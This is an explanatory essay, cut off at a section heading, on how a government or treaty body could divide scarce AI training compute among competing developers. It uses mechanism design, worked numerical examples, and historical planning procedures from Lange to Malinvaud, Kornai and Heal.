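# How a central authority can allocate scarce training compute among competing AI developers

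## The allocation problem and the terms needed to state it

Training compute is the processing capacity that developers use to train AI models. It comes from accelerators, which are chips suited to the arithmetic of AI training, such as graphics processing units (GPUs). The largest training runs use tens of thousands of them at once. When a government, a treaty body or another authority holds a stock of accelerators, or limits how many anyone may use, it has to decide how much each developer gets. This is difficult mainly because the authority does not know what more compute would be worth to each developer. The developers know this at least roughly, but they are competing with one another for the same compute. Economists have studied similar problems since the 1930s, at first for factories and raw materials. Much of that work now belongs to mechanism design, the study of rules that lead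 people with private information to a good collective result.

Compute is easier to allocate than the other inputs to AI. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, name data, algorithms and compute as the three technical inputs, and point out that data, algorithms and finished models are easy to share, so one developer's use takes nothing from another's. An accelerator cannot be copied, and while it is running one training job it is unavailable for any other. An authority can also count accelerators, hand them over or withhold them. Large clusters are hard to hide because they draw a great deal of power.

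A convenient unit is one accelerator held for a fixed period, say three months. This keeps the arithmetic simple but ignores the differences between accelerators.

### Scarcity in late 2026

Demand for accelerators exceeded supply for most of 2026. Nvidia, the leading maker, reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October, up 110% from a year earlier, and could apparently have sold more. In August its finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that customers' forecasts implied revenue would double the following year, but that short supplies would limit growth to about 70%. *What Nvidia’s Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania* (Martin, 2026) puts the unmet demand at more than $100 billion. Memory chips were the tightest constraint, and some buyers faced waits of eight to twelve months. Nvidia raised its growth forecast to 75% in November, partly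 because it had secured more supply, according to CRN's *Nvidia Boosts Next Year’s Revenue Forecast As Board Rules Out Huang’s Return* (2026). On 1 December Kress said demand still exceeded supply, according to *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang’s Return* (Mercer, 2026).

These statements come from a seller, and the forecasts behind them come from buyers who expect rationing and so have a reason to forecast high. Forss (2026), in *The AI infrastructure paradox*, calls announced demand a poor guide to durable investment. Rents are better evidence, since somebody pays them. 阮 (2026), in *英伟达算力芯片长期合约面临价格回落 虚实几何？*, an article in the Chinese newspaper *Securities Times*, cites listings on which the rent of Nvidia's H100 chip had risen 32% since December 2025 and that of the newer B300 had risen 80%. (The price of AI output is a worse gauge. Phillips (2026),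 in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, notes that GPU rents and the price of tokens, the units of text by which AI companies bill, moved in opposite directions during the year.)

By the end of November, the evidence of a shortage had become mixed. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply, and in The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*, brokers suggest that some startups had committed to more servers than they could use. Quoted rents on some multi-year contracts reportedly fell by 30 to 40% within weeks. Spot rents moved much less. According to 阮, over a month they fell by nearly 11% for the B300 and about 2% for the B200, but rose by almost 8% for the older H200. SpaceX cut its rent for small clusters of Nvidia's Blackwell chips from about $15 per GPU-hour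 to between $10 and $12. Elon Musk confirmed the cut but added that large clusters for training were still getting more expensive. The shortage therefore seems to be easing in parts of the market but persisting for the large clusters used in training, though a few weeks of prices are not enough to tell whether that will last.

The allocation problem would remain even if chips were plentiful. An authority that gives compute away will receive requests for more than it has as long as compute is worth anything, and a legal limit makes compute scarce no matter how many chips are made.

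### Where an authority has to allocate

Companies already ration products that are in short supply. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, closely monitors how the company allocates chips among its cloud customers, according to The Information's *Unpacking the Mystery of Getting Chip Allocation From Nvidia*. Unlike a company, which may favour whichever customers suit it, a public authority has to justify its choices.

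The simplest case is a public cluster, where a government buys accelerators and grants developers access to them, as South Korea has done. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, mentions academics, startups and low- and middle-income countries as possible recipients.

A legal limit on total compute raises the same problem even if the authority owns no chips. If a government, or a group of states under a treaty, limits how much training compute everyone together may use, somebody has to divide the permitted total. Heim and colleagues discuss a looser instrument with a similar purpose, a large reserve of compute that a government or an alliance would buy and use to adjust the pace of AI progress.

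Developers or their governments may also pool compute by agreement and appoint a body to allocate it. Sastry and colleagues list a joint AI megaproject among their illustrative mechanisms, and any such project would have to divide its compute among competing teams.

The arithmetic is the same in these cases, but the authority's powers differ. An authority that enforces a legal limit can charge for permits. One that runs a cluster for university groups can hardly sell compute to the highest bidder without defeating its purpose. Members of a voluntary pool can withdraw their accelerators if they dislike how the compute is divided.

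### The problem in symbols

Number the developers from 1 to n, and write xᵢ for the compute that developer i receives. Its value function Vᵢ gives what each amount of compute is worth to it, in money. If the total stock is C, the authority wants to

maximise V₁(x₁) + V₂(x₂) + … + Vₙ(xₙ), subject to x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ ≤ C, with no xᵢ below zero.

This formulation makes three assumptions. The first, which is doubtful in a race, is that each developer's value depends only on its own compute, so one developer's gain does not harm its rivals. The second is that compute can be divided into any amount, although a real training run may be useless below some minimum size. The third is that returns diminish, so each additional accelerator adds value, but less than the one before.

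A developer's marginal value is the value it would gain from a little more compute (the slope of Vᵢ at xᵢ). In the best allocation, all developers that receive compute have the same marginal value. If one had a higher marginal value than another, moving a little compute to it from the other would increase total value. A developer gets nothing if even its first accelerator would add less than the common marginal value.

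That argument rules out small improvements. Diminishing returns rule out large ones too. Call the common marginal value λ, and compare the allocation x, which uses up the whole stock, with any other feasible allocation y. When returns diminish, a value function never rises above the straight line that touches it at xᵢ, so for each developer

Vᵢ(yᵢ) ≤ Vᵢ(xᵢ) + λ(yᵢ − xᵢ).

The differences yᵢ − xᵢ sum to at most zero because y cannot use more than C, so adding these inequalities shows that the total value at y cannot exceed the total at x.

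The proof fails if returns to compute are increasing. Suppose two developers share 100 units, and each produces value x² from x units. Their marginal values are equal when each gets 50 units, but that split yields a total of 5,000, the lowest possible when all 100 units are used. Giving all the units to one developer yields 10,000.

Economists call λ the shadow price. It is the common marginal value at the best allocation. It is also the value of one more unit of total supply, because an extra unit would add λ whichever developer received it. An authority that runs a public cluster can compare the shadow price with the cost of buying more accelerators. Under a legal limit, the shadow price measures the value developers lose because the limit forbids one more unit.

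### Three developers and 100 thousand accelerators

In a simple example, three developers, A, B and C, share 100 thousand accelerators. The value of receiving x thousand accelerators is 5 ln x for A, 3 ln x for B and 2 ln x for C, where ln is the natural logarithm. Each doubling of a developer's compute adds the same amount of value, so returns diminish steadily. The example uses logarithms because they make the calculations easy. Nobody has measured real value functions of this form.

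The marginal values are 5/x, 3/x and 2/x. Setting each equal to λ gives the developers 5/λ, 3/λ and 2/λ, which add up to 10/λ. That sum has to equal 100, so λ is 0.1, and the best allocation is 50, 30 and 20.

| Developer | Value function | Marginal value | Best allocation (thousands) | Value at the best allocation | Value of an equal third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 ln x | 5/x | 50 | 19.56 | 17.53 |
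| B | 3 ln x | 3/x | 30 | 10.20 | 10.52 |
| C | 2 ln x | 2/x | 20 | 5.99 | 7.01 |
| Total | | | 100 | 35.76 | 35.07 |

The shadow price is 0.1 per thousand accelerators. As a check, a stock of 101 thousand, optimally divided, would raise the total by 0.0995.

An equal split yields 0.69 less total value than the best allocation. An authority that insisted on equal shares would need about 107 thousand accelerators to match what the best allocation achieves with 100 thousand. B and C still prefer the equal split, because the best allocation maximises total value and can leave some developers worse off than a cruder rule would.

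### Why asking developers what they need fails

The authority cannot see the developers' value functions, although we have assumed so far that it can. The obvious approach is therefore to ask each developer how much it needs and divide the available compute in proportion to the answers.

The developers cannot answer this question both honestly and sensibly. Compute is free under this rule and more of it is always worth more to A, so A wants the whole stock. But suppose the developers instead request the amounts they would receive at the best allocation, which are 50, 30 and 20. These requests add up to the stock, so each developer gets exactly what it asked for.

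If A asks for 100 and the others don't change their requests, the total is 150 and A receives 100/150 of the stock, or 66.7 thousand. Its value rises by 1.44. B drops to 20 thousand and C to 13.3 thousand, and together they lose 2.03, so A's exaggeration leaves the group worse off by 0.59. B and C have the same incentive to exaggerate. If a developer asks for r and the others together ask for R, its share is r/(r + R), which grows with r whatever R is. Without a ceiling on requests, each developer can always gain by asking for more.

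Suppose the authority caps each request at 100 thousand. Asking for the full amount is then a dominant strategy, meaning it is a participant's best choice whatever the others request. All three ask for the full amount and each gets a third, so the authority learns nothing from their requests.

Asking developers for their value functions and solving the allocation problem properly does not help. If A reports 10 ln x instead of 5 ln x, the solution gives it 10/15 of the stock, the same 66.7 thousand as before. Developers still have a reason to exaggerate, because a developer that reports a higher value receives more compute and gives up nothing in return.

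One remedy is a transfer, a payment between a participant and the authority that depends on the reports. Suppose the authority charges 0.1 for every thousand accelerators it allocates. A's exaggeration still brings it 16.7 thousand more accelerators, worth 1.44, but the extra charge is 1.67, so A would have done better to tell the truth. At that price A wants exactly 50 thousand. But 0.1 is the shadow price, which the authority could calculate only if it already knew the value functions. If it calculates the price from the reports, the developers can influence the price as well as the quantities.

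A procedure is incentive compatible when each participant serves its own interest by reporting truthfully, that is, by reporting its actual value function or whatever part of it the authority asks about. In the stronger form, truth is a dominant strategy, meaning it is a developer's best choice whatever its rivals report. The weaker form requires only that truthful reports be a Nash equilibrium, a set of reports from which no participant gains by changing its own alone. An auction where the winner pays its own bid usually has no dominant strategy, because the best bid depends on what the others bid, but it may well have an equilibrium. A truthful equilibrium is still useful, but it gives a developer a reason to be honest only if it expects the others to be honest too, and rival AI developers may not trust one another that much.

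Many procedures are iterative, meaning that the authority and the developers exchange messages over several rounds until an allocation emerges. Such a procedure converges if the successive proposals approach a fixed allocation, which need not be a good one. Suppose the three developers start with requests of 50, 30 and 20 and double them every round, up to the cap of 100. In the second round they ask for 100, 60 and 40, and the shares do not change. In the third they ask for 100, 100 and 80, which gives A and B 35.7 thousand each and C 28.6 thousand. From the fourth round on, all three ask for 100, and the procedure has converged to the equal split.

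Any allocation procedure therefore has to find the best allocation when developers' reports are true, and also get developers to report truthfully. Solving the problem from the reported value functions meets the first requirement but not the second. Giving everyone a third regardless of what they report removes any reason to lie, but it does not find the best allocation. Proofs that a procedure converges to the best allocation usually assume honest reports, and are easy to mistake for proofs that it meets both requirements.

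### Whose values count

The authority must choose what Vᵢ measures in the sum it maximises. If Vᵢ stands for commercial return, compute goes to the developers with the most lucrative products. An authority may care more about scientific results, or about safety research that earns its developer little. Heim and colleagues define allocation as shifting AI capabilities among actors and projects "to achieve some end", and the ends they mention range from clean energy and public health to defence against the misuse of AI.

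Such preferences enter the formal problem as weights. Suppose C works on safety, and the authority counts each unit of C's value double. The three terms become 5 ln x, 3 ln x and 4 ln x, the best allocation shifts to 41.7, 25 and 33.3 thousand accelerators, and the shadow price rises to 0.12. The mathematics is still sound, but A has lost 8.3 thousand accelerators because of a judgement about what matters. No procedure can make that judgement for the authority, because developers can report what compute is worth to them but not how much their gains should count against other people's.

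Developers also have a reason to lobby over the weights. A developer that cannot gain by misreporting its value function may still gain by persuading the authority that its work deserves a higher weight. Heim and colleagues warn that central control over compute may tempt companies to capture the regulator and tempt officials to abuse their position.

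## Planning by announced prices, 1936 to 1967

The first solutions to this kind of problem came out of a dispute about socialism. In 1920 the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued that a socialist state could not allocate machines and materials sensibly. Because the state would own them all, nobody would trade them and they would have no prices. Without prices, planners would be unable to tell which combination of inputs worked best, according to the summary in the Mises Institute's *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*.

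Oskar Lange, a Polish economist, replied in 1936 that prices need not come from a market. A manager choosing between two inputs needs to know only the terms on which one can replace the other, and a planning board can announce those terms. The board starts with arbitrary prices. Managers treat them as fixed, look for the cheapest way to produce, and report the quantities they want. The board then raises the price of whatever is in short supply, lowers the price of whatever is in surplus, and asks managers for new quantities. In the nineteenth century, Léon Walras had described markets as finding equilibrium by this kind of trial and error, which he called *tâtonnement*, or groping. Andreff (2026), in *Edmond Malinvaud and the theory of decentralised planning*, traces a similar rule for planners to a 1929 article by Taylor.

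This is a price-guided procedure, in which the authority announces prices and the participants answer with quantities. The authority would ask each developer how many accelerators it would take next quarter at a given rent. In the example with three developers, suppose the authority starts at 0.05 per thousand accelerators. A wants more until its marginal value, 5/x, falls to 0.05, so it asks for 100 thousand. B asks for 60 thousand and C for 40 thousand. The requests total twice the stock, so the authority raises the price. At 0.1 the developers ask for 50, 30 and 20 thousand, which is the best allocation, and the authority has found it without seeing any developer's value function.

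Lange also described a second, more authoritarian version, in which the board replaces consumers' preferences with its own. He thought it would work as a calculation but rejected it as undemocratic. Similarly, an authority allocating compute could give some developers' values more weight than others'. If it counts C's safety work double, it can reach the best allocation by charging A and B the shadow price of 0.12 and giving C a 50% discount.

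### Hayek's objection and the arrival of AI

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, objected that the planners had assumed away the hard part of the problem, which is that nobody knows all the resources, techniques and preferences in an economy. If somebody did, finding the best plan would be a matter of logic. Much of what matters is "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", such as a shipper's knowledge of which tramp steamers are sailing half-empty. Statistics cannot convey this knowledge to a central board, because compiling them means lumping together things that differ in quality and location. Hayek also thought that economic problems arise only because circumstances change, so a plan based on last month's statistics would be too out of date to solve current problems.

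Some of this knowledge is tacit, meaning that people have it but cannot put it into words. The Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* gives the example of a bank manager who senses that something is wrong with a borrower but cannot list the cues. A research lead who suspects that a training method is about to work may be similarly unable to explain why.

Lange's scheme escapes more of this than one might expect. His managers use whatever they know, tacit or not, to choose a quantity, and they send the board only that quantity. Hayek himself admired prices for just this economy. When tin becomes scarce, its users need to know only that it costs more, and they use less of it without learning why. The objection does more damage to a plan in which the centre collects everyone's value functions and computes the answer. (Lange himself came round to that idea late in life, when he wrote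 that a computer could solve the equations in less than a second.)

Announced prices still have two problems. The board has to price categories, so a single price for "one accelerator for three months" covers chips that differ in memory, networking and location. The board also revises its prices in rounds, and a developer's needs may change between rounds.

Whether AI has weakened Hayek's case is now in dispute. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that it has, because AI can turn local knowledge into data that a headquarters can use, and can process far more data than human managers could. Their model compares two arrangements, one where a headquarters owns the assets of N local units and one where the local managers own them. When local knowledge cannot leave the manager's head, local ownership does better. Once it can, central ownership is sure to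 do better if

g > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

Here g is the factor by which central coordination multiplies the return on a manager's effort, α is the share of that return a manager could get working alone, and K is the number of units the headquarters can process information from. With ten units and α at 0.2, coordination has to multiply returns by about 2.5 if the headquarters can process information from only five units, but by 1.24 if it can process information from all ten.

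Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's examples include Mrs. Fields Cookies, whose headquarters used a system from the 1980s to tell shops when to mix dough and which varieties to bake. Unlike a shop reporting sales to its own head office, rival AI developers have strong reasons to hide their research plans from a body that also deals with their competitors, so they may not hand over even what they could write down. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also concede that local decisions may work better in periods of turbulence and innovation, and frontier AI development is surely in such a period.

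The Cosmos Institute makes a deeper objection, also taken from Hayek, that some knowledge does not exist until competition produces it. Sony's market research found no demand for a tape player that could not record, but Akio Morita launched the Walkman in 1979 anyway. No planner, however powerful its computers, could have predicted the demand from existing data. Developers are often in Morita's position because the surest way to learn what a large training run is worth is to do it. The objection seems right, but it also applies to auctions and ordinary markets, because bids for compute are guesses too. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig note that model performance improves with compute along fairly regular curves, so in that respect the guesses are better than Sony's surveys were, although developers cannot tell from the curves what the improvement will earn.

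*Max*, a thought experiment about an AI planner with unlimited computing power, concludes that planning by setting quantities would still run into the conflicts of interest that hampered historical planning, whereas Lange-style prices might avoid them. The paper favors a third design, in which the planner leaves markets running and corrects their prices with taxes and subsidies.

### The rule for changing the price

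Lange left open how far the board should move a price in each round. Kenneth Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz supplied a rule in 1960, which Andreff gives in this form:

new price = max{0, old price + k × (total demand − supply)}.

The positive number k is the step size, which in the example is the price change per thousand accelerators of excess demand. The maximum keeps the price from falling below zero. At about the same time, Uzawa (1960), in *Market Mechanisms and Mathematical Programming*, treated tâtonnement as a general method for solving optimisation problems. He credited Paul Samuelson with the idea for linear problems and Arrow and Hurwicz with extending it to concave ones, where returns do not increase.

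The rule works because every price puts a ceiling on what any allocation could achieve. If developer i asks for xᵢ at price p, the inequality behind the proof that equal marginal values are best holds again, with p in place of λ. Adding it up over the developers shows that no allocation of 100 thousand accelerators can be worth more than

V₁(x₁) + V₂(x₂) + V₃(x₃) + p × (100 − total demand).

At a price of 0.05, the three requests would be worth a total of 42.69 if the authority could grant them, and the ceiling is 42.69 − 0.05 × 100, or 37.69. As the price rises, the ceiling changes at a rate equal to supply minus demand, so it falls whenever demand exceeds supply. Each sufficiently small price change therefore lowers the ceiling. The ceiling is lowest at a price of 0.1, where demand equals supply. It is then 35.76, the value of the best allocation.

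In a whole economy, price adjustment may never settle, even with small steps. Hugo Sonnenschein, Gérard Debreu and Rolf Mantel showed in 1973 and 1974 that demand for a good can rise with its price when people's incomes depend on prices. Compute allocation avoids this problem when there is a single resource with diminishing returns and developers' values are counted in money, because developers then always request less when the price rises.

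According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2007), early theorists were mostly interested in how much information and computation a mechanism needed, and left incentives aside. Incentives matter because a developer large enough to move the price can gain by understating its demand, but we assume for now that developers answer truthfully.

### How large a step to take

In the example total demand is 10/p, so the rule becomes

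new price = p + k(10/p − 100).

Starting from 0.05 with k at 0.0005, demand exceeds supply by 100 and the price rises by 0.05, landing exactly on 0.1. This is luck. From a starting price of 0.2, the same step size takes ten rounds to come within 1% of the right price. Other step sizes do quite differently from 0.05:

| Step size k | Prices in the first rounds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.060, 0.067, 0.072 | Within 1% after 32 rounds |
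| 0.0005 | 0.100 | Exact after one round |
| 0.001 | 0.150, 0.117, 0.102 | Within 1% after four rounds |
| 0.0022 | 0.270, 0.131, 0.079 | Ends up swinging between 0.077 and 0.143 |

The slope of the demand curve explains the pattern. Near a price of 0.1, a rise of 0.001 cuts total demand by about 1,000 accelerators. If the price is off by a small amount e, the next price is off by about (1 − 1000k)e. With k at 0.0005 the error halves each round, and with k at 0.001 it almost disappears in one round. If k is above 0.002, the correction overshoots by more than the original error, so the price cannot settle at 0.1. In the last row of the table, requests end up alternating indefinitely between about 130,000 and 70,000 accelerators.

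The authority cannot work out the limit of 0.002 in advance, because the slope depends on value functions it does not know. If compute were worth half as much to every developer, the right price would be 0.05 and the limit on k would be 0.001, so the step size that was nearly ideal before would be at the limit. A cautious authority will therefore choose a small step, which needs more rounds. If developers need a week to rework their training plans for each new price, there is time for thirteen rounds in a quarter. With k at 0.0001, requests after ten rounds still exceed the stock by 12.6 thousand.

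Working in percentages can make the choice easier. In a 1968 article that Andreff describes, the French economist Edmond Malinvaud used a rule of this kind, which raises the price by a fixed fraction of the percentage by which demand exceeds supply. In the example, a fraction of one takes the price from any starting point to 0.1 in a single round, and any fraction below two gets it there eventually. The same fractions work if everyone's values are halved. The rule works so well because a developer with a logarithmic value function spends the same sum on compute whatever the price. If requests were twice as sensitive to price, the limit on the fraction would fall from two to one.

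If the authority has to stop early, the requests it holds will not add up to the stock. In the example, it could scale them down proportionally after one round. Requests of 100, 60 and 40 would become 50, 30 and 20, which is the best allocation. This works because the value functions are logarithmic. If they were quadratic with the same curvature, the authority should instead take the same number of accelerators from each developer. So one round can be enough, but only if the authority knows the general shape of the value functions.

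Groves and Radner (1972), in *Allocation of Resources in a Team*, worked out the quadratic case. A resource manager announces one price, the enterprise managers reply with one set of demands, and everyone then acts on what they have learned. Expected output is as high as if the enterprises had sent the resource manager full details of their production. It is lower than under complete communication among all the managers, because each enterprise chooses its own technique without knowing the others' circumstances, but the percentage loss shrinks towards zero as the number of enterprises grows. The model assumes that everyone cooperates and that the resource manager knows the curvature. The result is encouraging for an authority that has little time to allocate compute, though the authority would need a reasonable idea of how quickly returns to compute diminish.

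### Malinvaud's procedure

Malinvaud worked closely with the French planning agency and wanted a procedure it could use. He thought the Arrow-Hurwicz rule was too slow. By Andreff's account, he held that a usable procedure could have only a few rounds, with each participant sending only a few numbers per round. Asking for more would produce bad data, because people given endless questionnaires start making up answers.

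The procedure in Malinvaud's *Decentralized Procedures for Planning* (1967) that is most useful here keeps the enterprises' answers from every round. The Arrow-Hurwicz rule uses each set of requests once, to change the price, and then discards it. Malinvaud's centre uses the accumulated answers to estimate what each enterprise can do, with a method that George Dantzig and Philip Wolfe published in 1961 for large linear programmes. Weitzman's *Iterative Multilevel Planning with Production Targets* (1970) describes this as approximating the enterprise's possibilities from the inside.

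To allocate compute this way, the authority would start each round by announcing a price. Each developer would reply with the number of accelerators it would take at that price and the value it would produce with them. The authority would add this programme to the developer's list. It would then assume that each developer can carry out any programme on its list or any average of them, and find the combination with the highest total value that uses no more accelerators than are available. That calculation also yields a shadow price based on the reports so far, which the authority would announce in the next round.

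Suppose the authority starts from an equal split and knows what each developer produces with a third of the stock. If it announces a price of 0.05, the first four rounds look like this, with accelerators in thousands and listed for A, B and C in turn:

| Round | Price | Answers | Plan | Value guaranteed | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0500 | 100, 60, 40 | 33.3, 33.3, 33.3 | 35.07 | 37.69 |
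| 2 | 0.0824 | 60.7, 36.4, 24.3 | 42.4, 33.3, 24.3 | 35.42 | 35.93 |
| 3 | 0.1095 | 45.7, 27.4, 18.3 | 47.6, 33.3, 19.0 | 35.70 | 35.80 |
| 4 | 0.0947 | 52.8, 31.7, 21.1 | 50, 30, 20 | 35.73 | 35.77 |

No compute moves in the first round, because all three developers ask for more than they have. By its report, A would gain 5.49 by going from 33.3 to 100 thousand, or 0.0824 per thousand. Neither B nor C would gain as much per thousand, so 0.0824 becomes the next price. At that price C asks for only 24.3 thousand. The authority now knows what C could do with less, and moves to A the 9.1 thousand that C no longer wants. By the reported figures, C loses 0.63 and A gains 0.99. In rounds 3 and 4, developers tie for the last few thousand on the reported figures, and the table splits these in proportion to the amount each could take. In round 4 this split happens to give exactly the best allocation.

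Every plan in the table is feasible. A's 42.4 thousand in round 2 is a weighted average of two programmes that A has already described, about two-thirds the smaller and one-third the larger. With diminishing returns, A can produce at least the same weighted average of their values. The real value is usually higher than this guaranteed value, and for the round 2 plan it is 35.63. The guaranteed value never falls, because the authority drops nothing from its lists. Last round's plan is still available, and the authority will replace it only with one that has a higher guaranteed value.

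The ceiling in the last column is calculated as before. The authority can compare it with the guaranteed value to judge when to stop. After the third round, the authority knows that no allocation can beat its plan by more than 0.10, and it may well decide that a fourth round is not worth another week of the developers' time. It could not make this comparison under the Arrow-Hurwicz rule, which produces no feasible plan until demand and supply match.

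The guarantees require honest answers, a feasible starting plan, and returns that do not increase. The last condition fails for training runs with a minimum size, because half of such a run may be worth nothing. When the conditions hold, the guaranteed value approaches the best possible value. If each developer's options are mixtures of a finite number of basic programmes, as in linear programming, the procedure finishes in a finite number of rounds, because the authority learns of a new programme in every round before the last. With smooth value functions like those in the example, the procedure may approach the best value without ever reaching it.

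Malinvaud's procedure is more demanding for both sides than Lange's. Under Lange's scheme, each developer sends one number per round, and the authority needs to know only the size of its stock and how far to move the price. Under Malinvaud's, the authority no longer has to choose a step size, but developers have to estimate what they would produce with amounts of compute they have never had, and express that output in a unit the authority can compare across developers. Revenue would work for commercial products, but the authority would have to put its own value on a safety result. The messages also grow with the number of goods. With five kinds of accelerator, the authority has to announce five prices, and each developer has to reply with five quantities and a value.

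Weitzman points out that managers rarely know everything their enterprise could do, but that they can work out the relevant part when somebody asks them a practical question. Their limited knowledge is therefore less of an obstacle when a central authority asks such a question by announcing a price. A developer then has to plan for only one set of circumstances, which is much easier than drawing a whole value function.

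Neither French nor Soviet planners adopted Malinvaud's model. Andreff reports that France instead used a simulation model called FIFI for its plan of 1971 to 1975. Planners used it to compare broad scenarios for the whole economy, without sending prices to enterprises or receiving plans from them. The French planning agency could not have changed prices from round to round anyway, because the administration fixed public-sector prices and left most others free.

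Soviet economists came closer. In 1966 they began work on a system of linked models that also relied on the Dantzig-Wolfe method, and by 1970 the state had 1,050 computing centres to support it. The calculation needed so many rounds that planners used the system to compare approximate variants of the plan. They first asked ministries and enterprises for made-up figures to test the system, and the test went well. But when planners asked them for the true figures to prepare the long-term plan for 1976 to 1990, they refused.

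## Planning by quotas and reported marginal values, 1965 to 1970

Planning offices in Eastern Europe mostly sent out quantities, not prices. According to Kornai's *Mathematical Planning of Structural Decisions* (1975), Hungary's National Planning Board provisionally divided materials and labour among the branches of industry and gave each an output target. The branches worked out what they could do with their quotas and asked for changes, which planners called counter-planning. The board then revised its figures. In the 1960s several economists tried to turn this bargaining into a procedure that would find the best plan.

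Quantity-guided procedures reversed the messages of Lange's scheme. The authority proposes an amount of compute for each developer, and each developer typically answers with its marginal value for compute at that amount. The authority then moves compute towards the developers with high marginal values and asks again. We still assume that developers answer honestly, although they would get more compute by exaggerating.

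### Kornai and Liptak's two-level planning

In *Two-Level Planning* (1965), the economist János Kornai and the mathematician Tamás Lipták split a linear programme for a whole economy into a central problem and a separate problem for each sector. The centre sets quotas. Each sector finds its best plan within them and reports how much one more unit of each quota would add. If another unit of labour is worth 100 in one sector and 50 in another, the centre should move labour to the first.

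To decide how much to move, Kornai and Liptak treated planning as a game between the centre and the sectors. They solved it by fictitious play, in which each side responds to the average of the other side's past moves. In every round the centre provisionally gives the whole stock to the sector with the highest average marginal value so far. It then averages this extreme allocation with all the earlier ones, so that in round N

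new quota = (N − 1)/N × old quota + 1/N × provisional quota.

Suppose the authority in the example starts with equal thirds. A, B and C report marginal values of 0.15, 0.09 and 0.06, so the authority provisionally allocates everything to A. Averaging this allocation with the equal thirds gives second-round quotas of 66.7, 16.7 and 16.7 thousand. B now has the highest average marginal value, and the third-round quotas are 44.4, 44.4 and 11.1 thousand. C then has the highest average, and the fourth-round quotas return to equal thirds.

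The swings become smaller because each new extreme allocation gets less weight than the last. The quotas eventually come as close to the best plan as the centre likes, though they may never reach it. As in Malinvaud's procedure, the centre can calculate a ceiling on the best plan's value to judge when to stop. In the example, the ceiling after four rounds is 37.10 and the best plan so far is worth 35.17, a gap of 1.93. Malinvaud's procedure had narrowed the gap to 0.10 after three rounds. Kornai did not think planners needed the exact optimum, since much of their data was inexact.

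A sector can report a marginal value only if its quota is large enough for it to operate. Albert and Hahnel, in *A Quiet Revolution in Welfare Economics*, object that the centre therefore has to know in advance the smallest quota each sector can operate with. Kornai's model avoids this problem by letting every sector import unlimited amounts of its product at a very high notional cost. An authority allocating compute could similarly tell developers to assume in their reports that they can rent more accelerators elsewhere at a very high price.

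Another difficulty is that marginal values in linear models change in jumps. Suppose each of a developer's first 50 thousand accelerators is worth three times as much as any later one. At exactly 50 thousand, the marginal value of losing an accelerator is three times that of gaining one, and it is unclear which to report. The best plan often puts several participants at such points. *Implications of Resource Directive Allocation Models for Organizational Design* concludes that in a broad class of linear models, a centre that tries to equalise marginal values is "almost surely doomed to failure". Lacaze (1978), in *Two Linear Decentralized Procedures*, saw this as the main difficulty with Kornai and Liptak's method, and proposed using each reported value only within the range where it holds. For compute, this suggests that a developer should report both its marginal value and how many accelerators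 that value applies to.

### Comparing each developer with the average

A gentler rule avoids the swings. Arrow (1975), in *Quantity Adjustments in Resource Allocation*, credits it to the American economist Stephen Marglin, who proposed it for a single resource:

change in xᵢ = k × (marginal value of i − average marginal value).

Developers with above-average marginal values gain compute and the others lose it. In the example, the average marginal value is 0.10 when each developer has a third of the compute. With k = 100, A gains 5,000 accelerators, B loses 1,000 and C loses 4,000.

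| Round | Allocation to A, B, C (thousands) | Marginal values | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33.3, 33.3, 33.3 | 0.150, 0.090, 0.060 | 35.07 |
| 1 | 38.3, 32.3, 29.3 | 0.130, 0.093, 0.068 | 35.42 |
| 2 | 41.7, 31.9, 26.4 | 0.120, 0.094, 0.076 | 35.59 |
| 5 | 46.9, 31.2, 21.9 | 0.107, 0.096, 0.091 | 35.73 |
| 10 | 49.4, 30.4, 20.2 | 0.101, 0.099, 0.099 | 35.75 |

The allocations always add up to 100 thousand, because differences from an average sum to zero. The total value rises in every round. For small steps, the gain is k times the sum of the squared differences from the average. In the first round this formula gives 100 × (0.05² + 0.01² + 0.04²), or 0.42. The actual gain is 0.35, because the marginal values move closer together during the step. If returns diminish, the gains stop only at the best allocation.

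The step size matters here as it did for prices. With k at 300, the first round already produces allocations of 48.3, 30.3 and 21.3 thousand. With k at 500, the allocations overshoot, and the total value falls from 35.54 to 35.42 in the second round. The limit on k in this example is about 460, which the authority cannot know in advance. But it can also ask developers for their total values and halve the step whenever the sum falls.

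The main advantage of quotas over announced prices is that the authority can stop after any round and hand out the compute. Every proposed allocation is feasible, and with small enough steps each is better than the last. Under the Arrow-Hurwicz price rule, requests still exceeded the stock by 12.6 thousand after ten rounds with a cautious step.

The questions are also easier to answer. A developer responding to a price has to find its best quantity among all possible quantities. Arrow points out that to report a marginal value, it needs to know only what would happen close to its present allocation. A developer with 33 thousand accelerators probably has a list of experiments waiting for the next thousand, and a fair idea of which it would drop if it lost a thousand.

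Planning by quotas gives the authority more work than planning by prices, because it must send each developer its own quota instead of announcing one price to everybody. With many resources, it may also have to calculate all their prices together, which Arrow shows is equivalent to running a statistical regression in each round. He thought the single-resource case made the method look easier than it is. But an authority that directly allocates five kinds of accelerator can average the reported marginal values for each kind separately, so allocating compute is nearly as simple as allocating a single resource.

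In 1969 the economist Geoffrey Heal published a similar procedure for a whole economy in "Planning without Prices". As Albert and Hahnel describe it, the planning board proposes an allocation of inputs, and firms reply with the output they could produce and the marginal productivity of each input. The board then shifts inputs towards the firms where they are most productive. Heal's version covers goods that firms make for one another and firms with several products. When returns diminish, it keeps the advantages of the simple rule, which are that plans are always feasible, keep improving and converge to the best one. *Planned Economies* (2021) points out that firms have to send more information, because each must report a marginal productivity for every resource in every output. A developer that trains language models, image models and robots on five kinds of accelerator would have to report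 fifteen marginal productivities.

### Weitzman's ambitious targets

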